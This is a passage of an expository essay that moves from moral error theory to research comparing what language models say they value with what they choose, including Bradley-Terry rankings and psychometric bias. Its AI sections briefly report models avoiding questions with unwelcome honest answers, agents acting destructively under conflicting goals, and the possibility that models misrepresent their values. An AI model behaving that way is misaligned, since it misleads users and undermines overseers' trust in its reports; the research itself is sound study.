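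The theory also seems to give people too many reasons. A car contains a lot of iron, and people need iron, so everyone who wants to be healthy would have a reason to eat a car. Schroeder accepts this consequence and says the reason has almost no weight, which is why it sounds absurd to mention it. He doesn't think a reason's weight depends on how strongly someone wants a thing, which matters for morality because a weak desire could then support a weighty reason.

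Schroeder's account works well for true beliefs. It is much less clear that being honest with a dying stranger would serve whatever aim a person has. Suppose the nurse is on the last shift before retirement and wants only to get to the airport. Schroeder could look for some slight way in which honesty would serve even this desire, but then the nurse's reason for honesty would have to do with catching a plane. Most people would say it has to do with the patient, so even if the theory correctly implies that the nurse has a reason to be honest, it seems to misidentify that reason.

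Olson accepts the natural facts that Schroeder appeals to. Brady (2011), in *New Waves in Metaethics*, summarises Olson's position as the view that hypothetical reasons are just non-normative relations between means and ends. For example, catching the noon train is a means of getting home, and there is nothing strange about that. So Olson and Schroeder may agree on all the facts about trains and desires, and disagree only about whether such facts are enough to make a moral judgement true.

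### Reasons for belief

Evidence seems to give people reasons for belief that don't depend on what they want, and Mackie denied that morality has this kind of authority. If a thermometer shows that a patient has a fever, the nurse has a reason to believe it, even if the nurse would rather not. But if all reasons depend on what people want, the nurse has no such reason, and no one has such a reason to believe the error theory either. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends moral reasons by finding the same supposed fault in reasons that almost everyone accepts.

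An error theorist can reply that a high thermometer reading makes a fever likely whether or not anybody *ought* to believe in the fever. Likewise, premises can entail a conclusion without there being an irreducibly normative reason to accept it. This reply, which Olson makes, shows that the error theory doesn't defeat itself, since its defenders can still offer evidence and valid arguments. But they must give up the idea that someone who ignores the evidence is making any mistake beyond breaking the rules of enquiry or failing to get something they want.

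In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) goes further and defends an error theory about all normative judgements, including those about reasons for belief and about taking the means to one's ends. He argues for it by trying to refute every alternative. For example, he argues against non-naturalists much as Jackson does, from supervenience to identity. But he also rejects expressivism and the reductive views that this argument leaves open.

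Streumer finds each of his arguments convincing on its own, yet he says that he can't believe the theory they jointly support. He thinks nobody can, because people can't believe something while explicitly thinking that there is no reason to believe it, and anyone who understands this theory knows that it implies there is no reason to believe it. He doesn't regard this as a fault, because a theory can be true even if nobody can believe it. He even argues that our inability to believe the theory makes it more likely to be true, since this inability undermines objections to it.

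Lillehammer and Möller (2015), in *We can believe the Error Theory*, deny that the theory is unbelievable. *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* argues instead that even if nobody can believe the theory, its implausible implications still count against it. The second reply seems right. Streumer can explain why people would reject his theory if it were true. But people would also reject it if it were false and absurd, so their inability to believe it is poor evidence for it.

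The reductionist can make use of Olson's more moderate reply. Olson says only that the thermometer reading makes a fever likely, without claiming that there is any further, irreducible reason to believe in the fever. A reductionist can similarly say that the lie harmed the family, or that fully informed people would object to it, without claiming any further authority. If ordinary talk of evidence can do without irreducible reasons, the error theorist has to explain why ordinary talk of right and wrong can't.

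### Witches and atoms

Brandt and Railton propose to revise the concept in roughly this way. They offer reforming definitions, which replace a word's ordinary meaning with a similar one that is clearer or more useful. Their definitions omit the claim that moral facts necessarily give everyone a reason to act. On Railton's account, the lie could be wrong because it doesn't give everyone's interests equal weight, even if this nurse has no reason to care about that. Most people do have a reason to care, because they sympathise with others and need others to trust them. Defenders of these definitions can therefore say that moral facts are normative enough for practical purposes.

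Joyce thinks this changes the subject. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he argues that authority over people, regardless of what they want, is a non-negotiable part of moral concepts, so a concept without it is not a moral one. One of his examples is the Polynesian concept of *tapu*, which involved a kind of pollution that could spread by contact and be washed away with rituals, though Europeans were tempted to translate it as "morally forbidden". Someone who doesn't believe in such pollution should conclude that nothing is *tapu*. It would be misleading to keep using the word for whatever the islanders had good reasons to avoid.

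"Witch" is similar. When people in Europe stopped believing that anyone had magical powers, they concluded that there were no witches. They could have decided that witches were real but had no magic, and used the word for the solitary women their ancestors had accused, but this would have been strange and rather cruel. Scientists treated "atom" differently. The word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and many chemists thought atoms had no parts. When physicists discovered that atoms do have parts, and later split them, they concluded that people had been wrong about atoms, not that atoms didn't exist.

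A plausible explanation of the difference is that chemists could still use the revised concept of an atom for nearly everything they had used the old one for. They had used it to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, and that explanation doesn't depend on whether an atom has a nucleus. People used the concept of a witch to explain dead cattle and to justify executions, and they couldn't use a concept of a witch without magic for either purpose. On this view, a revised concept is still the same concept if people can use it for most of what they used the old one for.

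People use moral concepts for several purposes, and a reforming definition would still serve some of them. With Railton's concept of rightness, people could still criticise a hospital that ignores patients' families, settle on common rules and teach children to consider others. They could not use it to tell an indifferent person that he has a reason to stop acting wrongly, unless stopping would get him something he wants. Joyce also thinks that morality's apparent authority helps people resist temptation, because a person who regards an act as simply forbidden is less likely to calculate whether it would benefit him. This is a psychological claim, and he would need evidence that a concept with less authority can't have the same effect.

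The claim to authority may also not be essential to ordinary moral judgement. Stephen Finlay, whose criticisms Olson answers in Brady's collection, argues that ordinary speakers don't make the error. On his view, they judge acts relative to ends or standards which they usually don't mention because their listeners share them. Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, argues that even Mackie thought only some moral judgements involve a commitment to objective values. Pölzler and Wright found widespread doubts about objective moral truth, which also suggests that the claim isn't essential. A person might express such doubts in a questionnaire and still treat a murderer's own wishes as irrelevant. But if so many people can give up objectivity in theory and still have moral opinions, the analogy with witches looks weak.

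Unlike Streumer, Joyce accepts that people have reasons based on their desires, and this may also count against him. *The tale of a moderate normative skeptic* argues that one can build close approximations to morality out of these reasons, which makes revising morality more attractive than declaring it all false. Joyce himself recommends that people who accept the error theory go on talking about right and wrong as a kind of useful fiction. Terence Cuneo and Sean Christy reply that naturalists can provide the same benefits, if any, without the pretence. This reply is strong for people who would otherwise accept a naturalist's definition, but it won't persuade Joyce if he is right that the definition leaves out the authority that makes the fiction useful.

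Lewis held that, strictly speaking, Mackie is right, because genuine values would have to meet a condition that nothing can meet. Loosely speaking, however, he thought the name "value" may go to something that deserves it imperfectly, and he proposed the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He considered the choice between denying that there are values and accepting the imperfect ones to be mostly a matter of temperament. Joyce has since moved some way towards this view, arguing in *Metaethical pluralism* that both moral naturalism and moral scepticism may be permissible positions.

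Lewis is probably right that no hidden fact about the word "value" will settle the matter. But the choice need not come down to temperament alone, because people can ask what they need the word for and whether the imperfect candidate is good enough. They would have to answer that practical question before using measurements of the revised property as measurements of value. A hospital that adopted Railton's definition might be able to show the nurse that the lie was wrong. But if the nurse asked why that should matter to someone who didn't care, the hospital would have to find something else the nurse did care about.

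## Comparing what language models say they value with what they choose

A hospital that wants to know what a nurse cares about can ask the nurse or watch what the nurse does. Economists call the results stated and revealed preferences, respectively. Researchers have begun to make the same comparison for language models, which are programs trained to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In this research, saying that a model prefers or values something usually means only that its answers tend to favour it. For example, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use "preference" descriptively in *AI Revealed Preferences* and take no position on whether models have experiences.

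### Where the stated values come from

If someone asks a model whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, its answer depends on its developer's written principles, its training and the prompt. Anthropic publishes the principles it wants its Claude models to follow in a "constitution", and OpenAI does the same for its models in a "Model Spec". In training, a model first learns to predict text that people have written, including many opinions about truth and privacy. The developer then trains the model further towards the kinds of answer it wants, so a model can learn to recite a principle the way it learns to recite a fact. The prompt is the text the model receives before it replies, and an instruction there to play an environmentalist can change which values the model professes.

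*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an expressed value as the joint product of training, the prompt and any reasoning the model writes out before answering. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with survey data from about 95,000 people. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range, and most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. The paper concludes that models have a stable core of values, but the clustering may show only that developers train their models to answer such questions in similar ways. Finding out whether the models act on those answers requires a different test.

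### Turning choices into a ranking

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) devised a test called LitmusValues. They condensed Anthropic's and OpenAI's principles into 16 values, including truthfulness, care, privacy and creativity. To get a stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values was more important to uphold. They asked about every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions.

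The revealed ranking is based on 3,000 dilemmas, a collection called AIRiskDilemmas. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expanded short yes-or-no questions into detailed scenarios and listed the values that support each option. In one scenario, an AI system discovers that a second AI is exaggerating how well an experimental drug works, but terminally ill children will die without the drug. If the model under test reports the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over collaboration and protection.

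Researchers commonly convert such wins into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value *i* a strength β and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

One then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Chiu and colleagues use Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same relation but multiply β by 400/ln 10, or about 174. The traditional Elo method also adjusts the ratings after each contest, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the contests at once.

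Suppose a model faces 30 dilemmas for each pair of three values:

| Pair | Wins |
|---|---|
| Privacy against truthfulness | 20 to 10 |
| Truthfulness against care | 20 to 10 |
| Privacy against care | 24 to 6 |

The odds are two to one in each of the first two pairs, so the formula predicts four to one in the third, which is exactly 24 wins to 6. Odds of two to one correspond to a difference of about 120 Elo points. Only the differences between scores matter, so care can be set to 0, which puts truthfulness at about 120 and privacy at about 241.

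If care had beaten privacy by 20 to 10, the model's choices would have formed a cycle, and the best fit would have given all three values the same score. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the model had no preferences, although it had a clear one in every pair.

The last step is to correlate the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values, Spearman's correlation is

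$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose our model, when asked directly, ranks truthfulness first, care second and privacy third. Its choices in the table put privacy first, truthfulness second and care third. The differences in rank are 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is −0.5. Both rankings put truthfulness above care, but moving privacy from last to first is enough to make the correlation negative.

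Chiu and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's stated ranking of 16 values and the ranking implied by its choices. It was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about it and 1st when choosing. That change alone would only reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.73, so many other values must have moved too. Two random orderings of 16 items have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 more than a fifth of the time, so the results suggest that each model's two rankings were unrelated rather than opposed.

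The revealed rankings correspond to differences in what models choose. In one scenario, an AI writing teacher has instructions to grade only technique, but a student's essay contains a disguised plea for help. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which rank care among their top three values, chose to tell a human. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rank it 10th and 11th, did not. But several values can support the same option, so a value can score higher because of the others that appear with it. If privacy usually supports the more cautious option, a model that favours caution will seem to value privacy highly.

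### Letting the model decline to choose

Chiu and colleagues made the models pick one of two values every time. If a model has no settled preference between truthfulness and care, its answer still counts as a preference in the ranking. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore repeated the comparison on 24 models and in some conditions also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". They excluded these neutral answers from the rankings.

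| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models were allowed to give neutral answers, they did so on between 48% and 100% of the questions about values. Discarding those answers left the comparisons on which a model had a firmer preference, and these matched its choices better. This is good evidence that forcing models to choose had added noise to their stated rankings. But the figure of 0.7 covers only the preferences a model stated when it could have answered neutrally, and a model that always answers "depends" has no stated ranking to compare.

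Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, leaving few decisive choices to rank. The near-zero correlations in the last row therefore don't show that models contradict themselves.

One reason to prefer the middle condition is that a dilemma supplies details missing from the general question of whether honesty matters more than kindness. "Depends" is a sensible answer to that question, and the nurse might well refuse to answer it without hearing about the patient. A model at work also has to produce some response, even if it would call the case a tie, so forcing a choice in a dilemma at least shows which way it would go.

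Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This helped a few models but made many worse, including all the Claude models. They report that Andy Liu and colleagues had more success with fewer values in *Generative value conflicts reveal LLM priorities* (2025), where such instructions improved alignment by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six. Liu and colleagues also found that models shifted from "protective" to "personal" values when they could answer freely instead of choosing between two options.

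### Principles, actions and mismatches

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 questions about general principles, rather than having them rank many values, and then tested whether the models followed those principles in particular cases. One question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the related cases, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one or two other people.

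The researchers asked each general question in ten paraphrases. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten but follows it in only half of the cases, the deviation is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of this is probably real inconsistency, but some of the questions don't test for it. In one pair, the first question is whether people prioritise looks over money when choosing partners. In the second, the model plays Peter and has to choose between an attractive woman and a richer one. It wouldn't be inconsistent to answer that most people care more about looks and then have Peter choose the richer woman. In another pair, a model that has rejected gender stereotypes must choose "he" or "she" for a nurse, with no neutral option.

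In a larger study, *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values, they asked models whether they agreed with the value. Separately, for each setting and value, they had the models choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

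They report their main results as F1 scores, which ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Because they treat "disagree" as the answer to be detected, the score for a set of items is

$$F_1=\frac{2b}{2b+m}$$

where *b* is the number of items on which the model rejects the value both times and *m* is the number of mismatches. The formula ignores the items on which the model accepts the value both times, and these are the majority. Suppose that out of 100 items a model accepts the value both times on 75, rejects it both times on 10 and is inconsistent on 15. Its F1 score is 20/35, or 0.57, although 85% of its answers match.

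This is close to the result for GPT-4o-mini, which was inconsistent on 15.5% of the items. The range across all the models was 14% to 19%. These figures overstate the models' consistency, since a model that agrees with nearly everything will seldom contradict itself. Even so, if a model's statements and choices were unrelated, and it accepted the value three-quarters of the time in each, they would differ on 37.5% of the items. So most of these models chose actions that matched their statements much more often than chance would predict, and the gap between statements and choices is smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

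Some of the mismatches are also debatable. In one, a model disagreed with the value of "social power" at work in India, but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as endorsing dominance over others, but many managers who dislike dominating people would recognise such actions as their job.

### Whether a hypothetical choice reveals anything

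Wang and colleagues object that the "revealed" preferences in Gu's experiment aren't revealed. A model that says it would swerve is describing what it would do in an imaginary car, and its answer has no consequences. The same objection could be made to Chiu's dilemmas.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, openly describe their main method as measuring stated preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model similar to Bradley-Terry, except that each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

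$$P(x\text{ beats }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the one among privacy, truthfulness and care.

Coherent answers can be disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly, so even two kinds of statement from one model can conflict. They suggest that models use their utilities to make decisions, because the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions. But those questions were hypothetical too, such as which painting the model would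 save from a museum fire.

Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models avoided the longer version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even if the tedious and creative outputs were equally long. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, which means that a model would choose an otherwise similar question without one about 86% of the time.

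They also had models write whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to questions people posted on Quora. This may partly be a preference for a style of prose, because models wrote the leisure questions, people wrote the Quora questions, and Wang and colleagues found separately that models prefer well-written questions.

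Economists make people live with their choices to give them a reason to choose honestly. Wang and colleagues argue that their design works in the same way, since the model must do the work it chooses. But sorting 160 words takes a person time and patience, and nobody knows whether it is any burden to a model. Even if it isn't, the design gives direct evidence of which tasks a model will take on, because researchers can see which ones it does take on. Chiu's dilemmas are harder to test this way, because researchers can't let a model decide the fate of real children.

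### Preferences that do not carry over

A model's choices might be coherent and still have no influence on anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences about countries, religions, animals and policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

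Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome that the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after the model was urged to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the writing models were capable of doing better. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause.

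So the preferences didn't work as incentives. They could still be real, since a translator who prefers one charity to another may translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) compared language models' responses to 15 standard tests of social preference with their play in three games where a player could gain at the expense of others or of a shared environment. Preferences inferred from the tests didn't consistently predict how the language models played, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in the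 others. This suggests that the language models' conduct had some regularity that the tests missed.

The difference between what models say they value and what they choose may be larger when they act on their own. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that do well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively as autonomous agents when their goals conflict or they are under social pressure. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the difference to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Many tests of agents also use invented situations, though the model has to do more than pick an option.

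There is little evidence from real use. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) took its scenarios from Reddit posts, but the models tested chose between actions written by other models. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models agreed almost perfectly with one another about their values, far more than people do, but often didn't act as they had said they would. Real conversations would be better evidence, but Chiu and colleagues point out that users influence which values a model shows in them. For example, someone who treats a model as a tool may bring out the values of an assistant.

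### What a gap can mean

A mismatch between the values a model states and the choices it makes isn't enough to show insincerity, though we may suspect it in a person who does the same. Chiu and colleagues prefer revealed preferences partly because a capable model might misrepresent its values. But counting a model's answers can't establish that it has one set of values and reports another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that their methods describe observable behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. Insincerity is also a strange explanation in the case of privacy, because a model that wanted to please its developer would have no obvious reason to understate how much it favours privacy.

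In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the models' dialogue often departed from their stated values, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. The reasoning may have had little influence on what the models wrote next, though one could also call it a pretence.

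A model may also have no definite preference to report. If it favours truthfulness in one setting and care in another, and answers "depends" whenever it can, it may be like Schwitzgebel's Alfred, who is only "kind of" grateful to his colleague. Forcing it to choose will produce a ranking, but different dilemmas may produce a different one.

A model can also have a definite preference but choose actions that serve it poorly. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate both what a model prefers and how far ahead it plans, since a move that looks selfish may come from failing to foresee its consequences. Yamin and colleagues similarly try to separate mistaken factual beliefs from misaligned preferences.

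Finally, the gap may come from the choice of dilemmas. A revealed ranking depends on the mix of cases, just as the nurse's frequency of honest answers depended partly on the ward. Someone who ranks truthfulness above care hasn't said how much harm they would accept to avoid a lie. Researchers could therefore move truthfulness down the revealed ranking by writing dilemmas that mostly set small lies against children's lives, or up by setting serious frauds against hurt feelings, without any change in the model.

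## Whether the scores measure a stable disposition

A test of a model's values can be unreliable, with scores that change with the wording of the questions, like a bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it. It can also be reliable but invalid, if the score stays the same because of something other than the model's values. A scale that always adds five kilos is reliable but invalid in this sense.

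In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to use psychological tests on models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual checks on a test's reliability and validity. To assess reliability, researchers can repeat the test, give a second version of it, or see whether questions about the same trait get similar answers. They often summarise that last check with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as the answers become more strongly correlated. A test has content validity if its questions cover everything it is supposed to measure, and criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside standard, such as later conduct. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it claims to measure.

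The evidence on reliability is mixed. According to Ye and colleagues, models often have alphas above 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests, yet change their answers when researchers reword the questions or reorder the options. The standard questionnaires may also have been in the models' training text, in which case the models could be repeating familiar answers.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

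Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Psychologists detect this by wording some statements in the opposite direction. An honest person should agree with "I tell the truth even when it is awkward" and disagree with "I would lie to get out of an awkward conversation". Someone who agrees with both shows a habit of agreeing.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a directional bias and noise:

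$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *x* is the answer of respondent *i* to item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, *b* is the bias and ε is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. Reversing the wording flips the effect of the trait but leaves the bias alone. If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average answers to forward and reverse items, we can therefore estimate both:

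$$\hat\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \hat b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m$$

Suppose a model rates statements about honesty from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and averages 4.5 on the forward items and 4.1 on the reverse items. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.5 − 4.1)/2 = 3.2, which is almost neutral, and the bias is (4.5 + 4.1)/2 − 3 = 1.3. A researcher who used only the forward items would have scored the model as very honest, at 4.5, while one who used only the reverse items, which are scored by subtracting the rating from 6, would have scored it as rather dishonest, at 1.9.

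Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Among people, the forward and reverse averages correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 on the five traits, as expected if traits drove the answers. Among models, they correlated at +0.61 to +0.81. Under the equation above, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between respondents, where ρ is this correlation. That comes to 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

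The bias favoured high answers in some models and low answers in others, so it wasn't simply a tendency to agree. It also affected tasks in which models chose between options. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to seek risk. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, different models' answers seemed most consistent where nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. Where the scoring directions were evenly balanced, the correlations between items fell to about zero, so the high alphas came mostly from the bias.

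These tests concerned personality and attitudes to risk, not moral values. The percentages describe differences *between* models, so bias could account for most of the variation even if each model had a definite personality, provided developers had trained them all to have much the same one. That seems unlikely, because the models clustered near the midpoint of every trait, and it would be odd for developers to want an assistant of only average agreeableness. A better reason for caution is that 46 of the 56 models were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed about half as much bias, though still more than twice as much as the average person.

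### Instruments built for validity

One response is to design better tests. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 104 questions that people had put to chatbots or to other people, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. They then recruited 681 people, who rated how close some of the answers were to their own thoughts and completed a standard questionnaire about values. An answer counts as an item for benevolence only if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's benevolence scores. This precaution seems worthwhile, because when Han and colleagues checked samples from two older collections in the same way, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their labeled values.

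Han and colleagues also reverse the order of the options in half of their prompts, and subtract a model's average rating over all items from its score on each value. If we apply Meyer's equation, the subtraction removes a constant bias:

$$(\theta_v+b)-(\bar\theta+b)=\theta_v-\bar\theta$$

where θ with the subscript *v* is the model's score on one value and θ with a bar is its average over all items. What remains is a set of relative priorities, which can't show whether a model cares much about any of the values. On this measure, most of the 44 models put benevolence, security and self-direction above tradition, power and achievement.

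The alphas ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, but these are less reassuring because the items for each value all run in the same direction, so a shared bias could have raised them. The fact that benevolent people identify with an answer is also good evidence about people who choose it, but it may not be good evidence about a model, which might favour the same answer because of its style.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) test whether different ways of measuring values agree, using 5,144 situations that include Chiu's dilemmas. Models rated each possible response on its own, chose between two responses presented in both orders, and wrote a response of their own. Of the 35 configurations (a model with fixed settings), 17 gave enough usable ratings and choices. The median configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The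 effect passed all the researchers' checks for ten of the 17. This is good evidence that ratings help predict choices.

The scores don't show that a model has a single profile of values. In one situation that called for help, for example, GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, consistently chose a different one when it had to compare them, and wrote about legal options and safety when it answered freely. Across configurations, rankings of ten values had a median correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues recommend reporting the three results separately. They don't claim to have shown that the profiles differ, because they could not score enough of the free answers to tell.

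### Whether moral choices form an order

Some tests don't require anyone to know the right answers. For example, a model violates transitivity if it rates cruelty worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than cruelty, whichever ranking is morally correct.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each model had to choose the worse of two violations. The researchers presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option rather than collecting repeated answers.

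| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| Every choice favours a single ranking with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Every choice favours a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The standard for mixtures allows a model to have several rankings and apply a different one each time. Any ranking that puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* also puts *x* above *z*, so the probabilities must satisfy

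$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1$$

along with some further conditions when there are seven principles. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the 50% standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% standard in six.

Although Wasson and colleagues call the structure partial and unstable, 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. There are 7! possible rankings and 2²¹ possible patterns of choice, so a model that chose at random in each pair would produce a ranking about once in 416 sets. But the structure needn't come from weighing moral principles. Human raters considered the examples of physical harm more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level, so a model could have ranked the examples by severity. A model that always picked the first option would also produce a perfect ranking if the principles always appeared in the same sequence, and swapping the order of the options in every pair would reverse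 that ranking.

Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This figure may overstate the effect, because a ranking of seven principles counts as different if two neighbours swap places. The change was larger in one of Grok's sets, where physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad. Chetvergov and colleagues also found that option order affected choices in all 18 configurations that met their criteria for this test, but even in the most extreme case the model chose option A only about 66% of the time, instead of 50%.

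Averaging can hide such instability. In this invented example, each entry is the probability that a model judges the first violation worse:

| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm against disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Disloyalty against sacrilege | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Harm against sacrilege | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Both sets contain a cycle, but averaging them produces a consistent ranking in which harm is worse than disloyalty and disloyalty is worse than sacrilege. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same hierarchy, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Gemini's averages met the standard for mixtures, although none of its 12 individual sets did. Still, physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings from individual sets, so averaging doesn't account for the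 whole hierarchy.

The models also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers left open whether models that deliberate first would be more consistent. They couldn't test Claude models because Anthropic doesn't make the probabilities available.

### Judging advice without an answer key

Economists who estimate the value of clean rivers have a similar problem, because there is no market price to check their estimates against. They ask people whether they would vote for a policy at a given cost, then check whether the answers change with the things that ought to matter. Alexander and Kling applied this method to six models in *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), using a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household of four with a given income on whether to vote for a cleaner watershed, at taxes of $20 to $3,000 a year for five years.

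Alexander and Kling had a good reason to make the model an adviser. An adviser who recommends paying less for a larger benefit than for a smaller one has made a mistake, whereas a person who gives that answer about their own spending may have found the survey difficult.

The most basic test is whether support falls as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even at the highest tax. At a tax of $3,000, GPT-4o mini recommended it 87% of the time, while the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did so 0% and 8% of the time. Recommendations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o varied with the price of cleaning a distant watershed, but changed little with the price of cleaning the household's own.

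A scope test checks whether a model values a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. The study region included the local watershed and was about 25 times its size, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improvements to the whole region below the same improvements to the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models passed every scope comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. No model's valuation fell as income rose.

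The results were less consistent when the questions were asked in different ways. In an earlier round, when asked the most a household with an income of $100,000 should pay, Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. It later recommended paying $3,000 every time, even though the household's income was lower. Letting Haiku reason first made its answers 2.8 times as large. The newest models passed the basic tests, but their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people in the original survey.

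Many comparisons counted as passes only because the taxes stopped at $3,000. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so a habit of choosing the last option could explain why some models seemed indifferent to price. A model could also pass by following a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income. Alexander and Kling say that passing shows the answers "are coherent, not that they are correct". A similar test of honesty might check whether a model ever objects less to a lie when the lie harms more people and nothing else changes.

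### More consistent without better judgement

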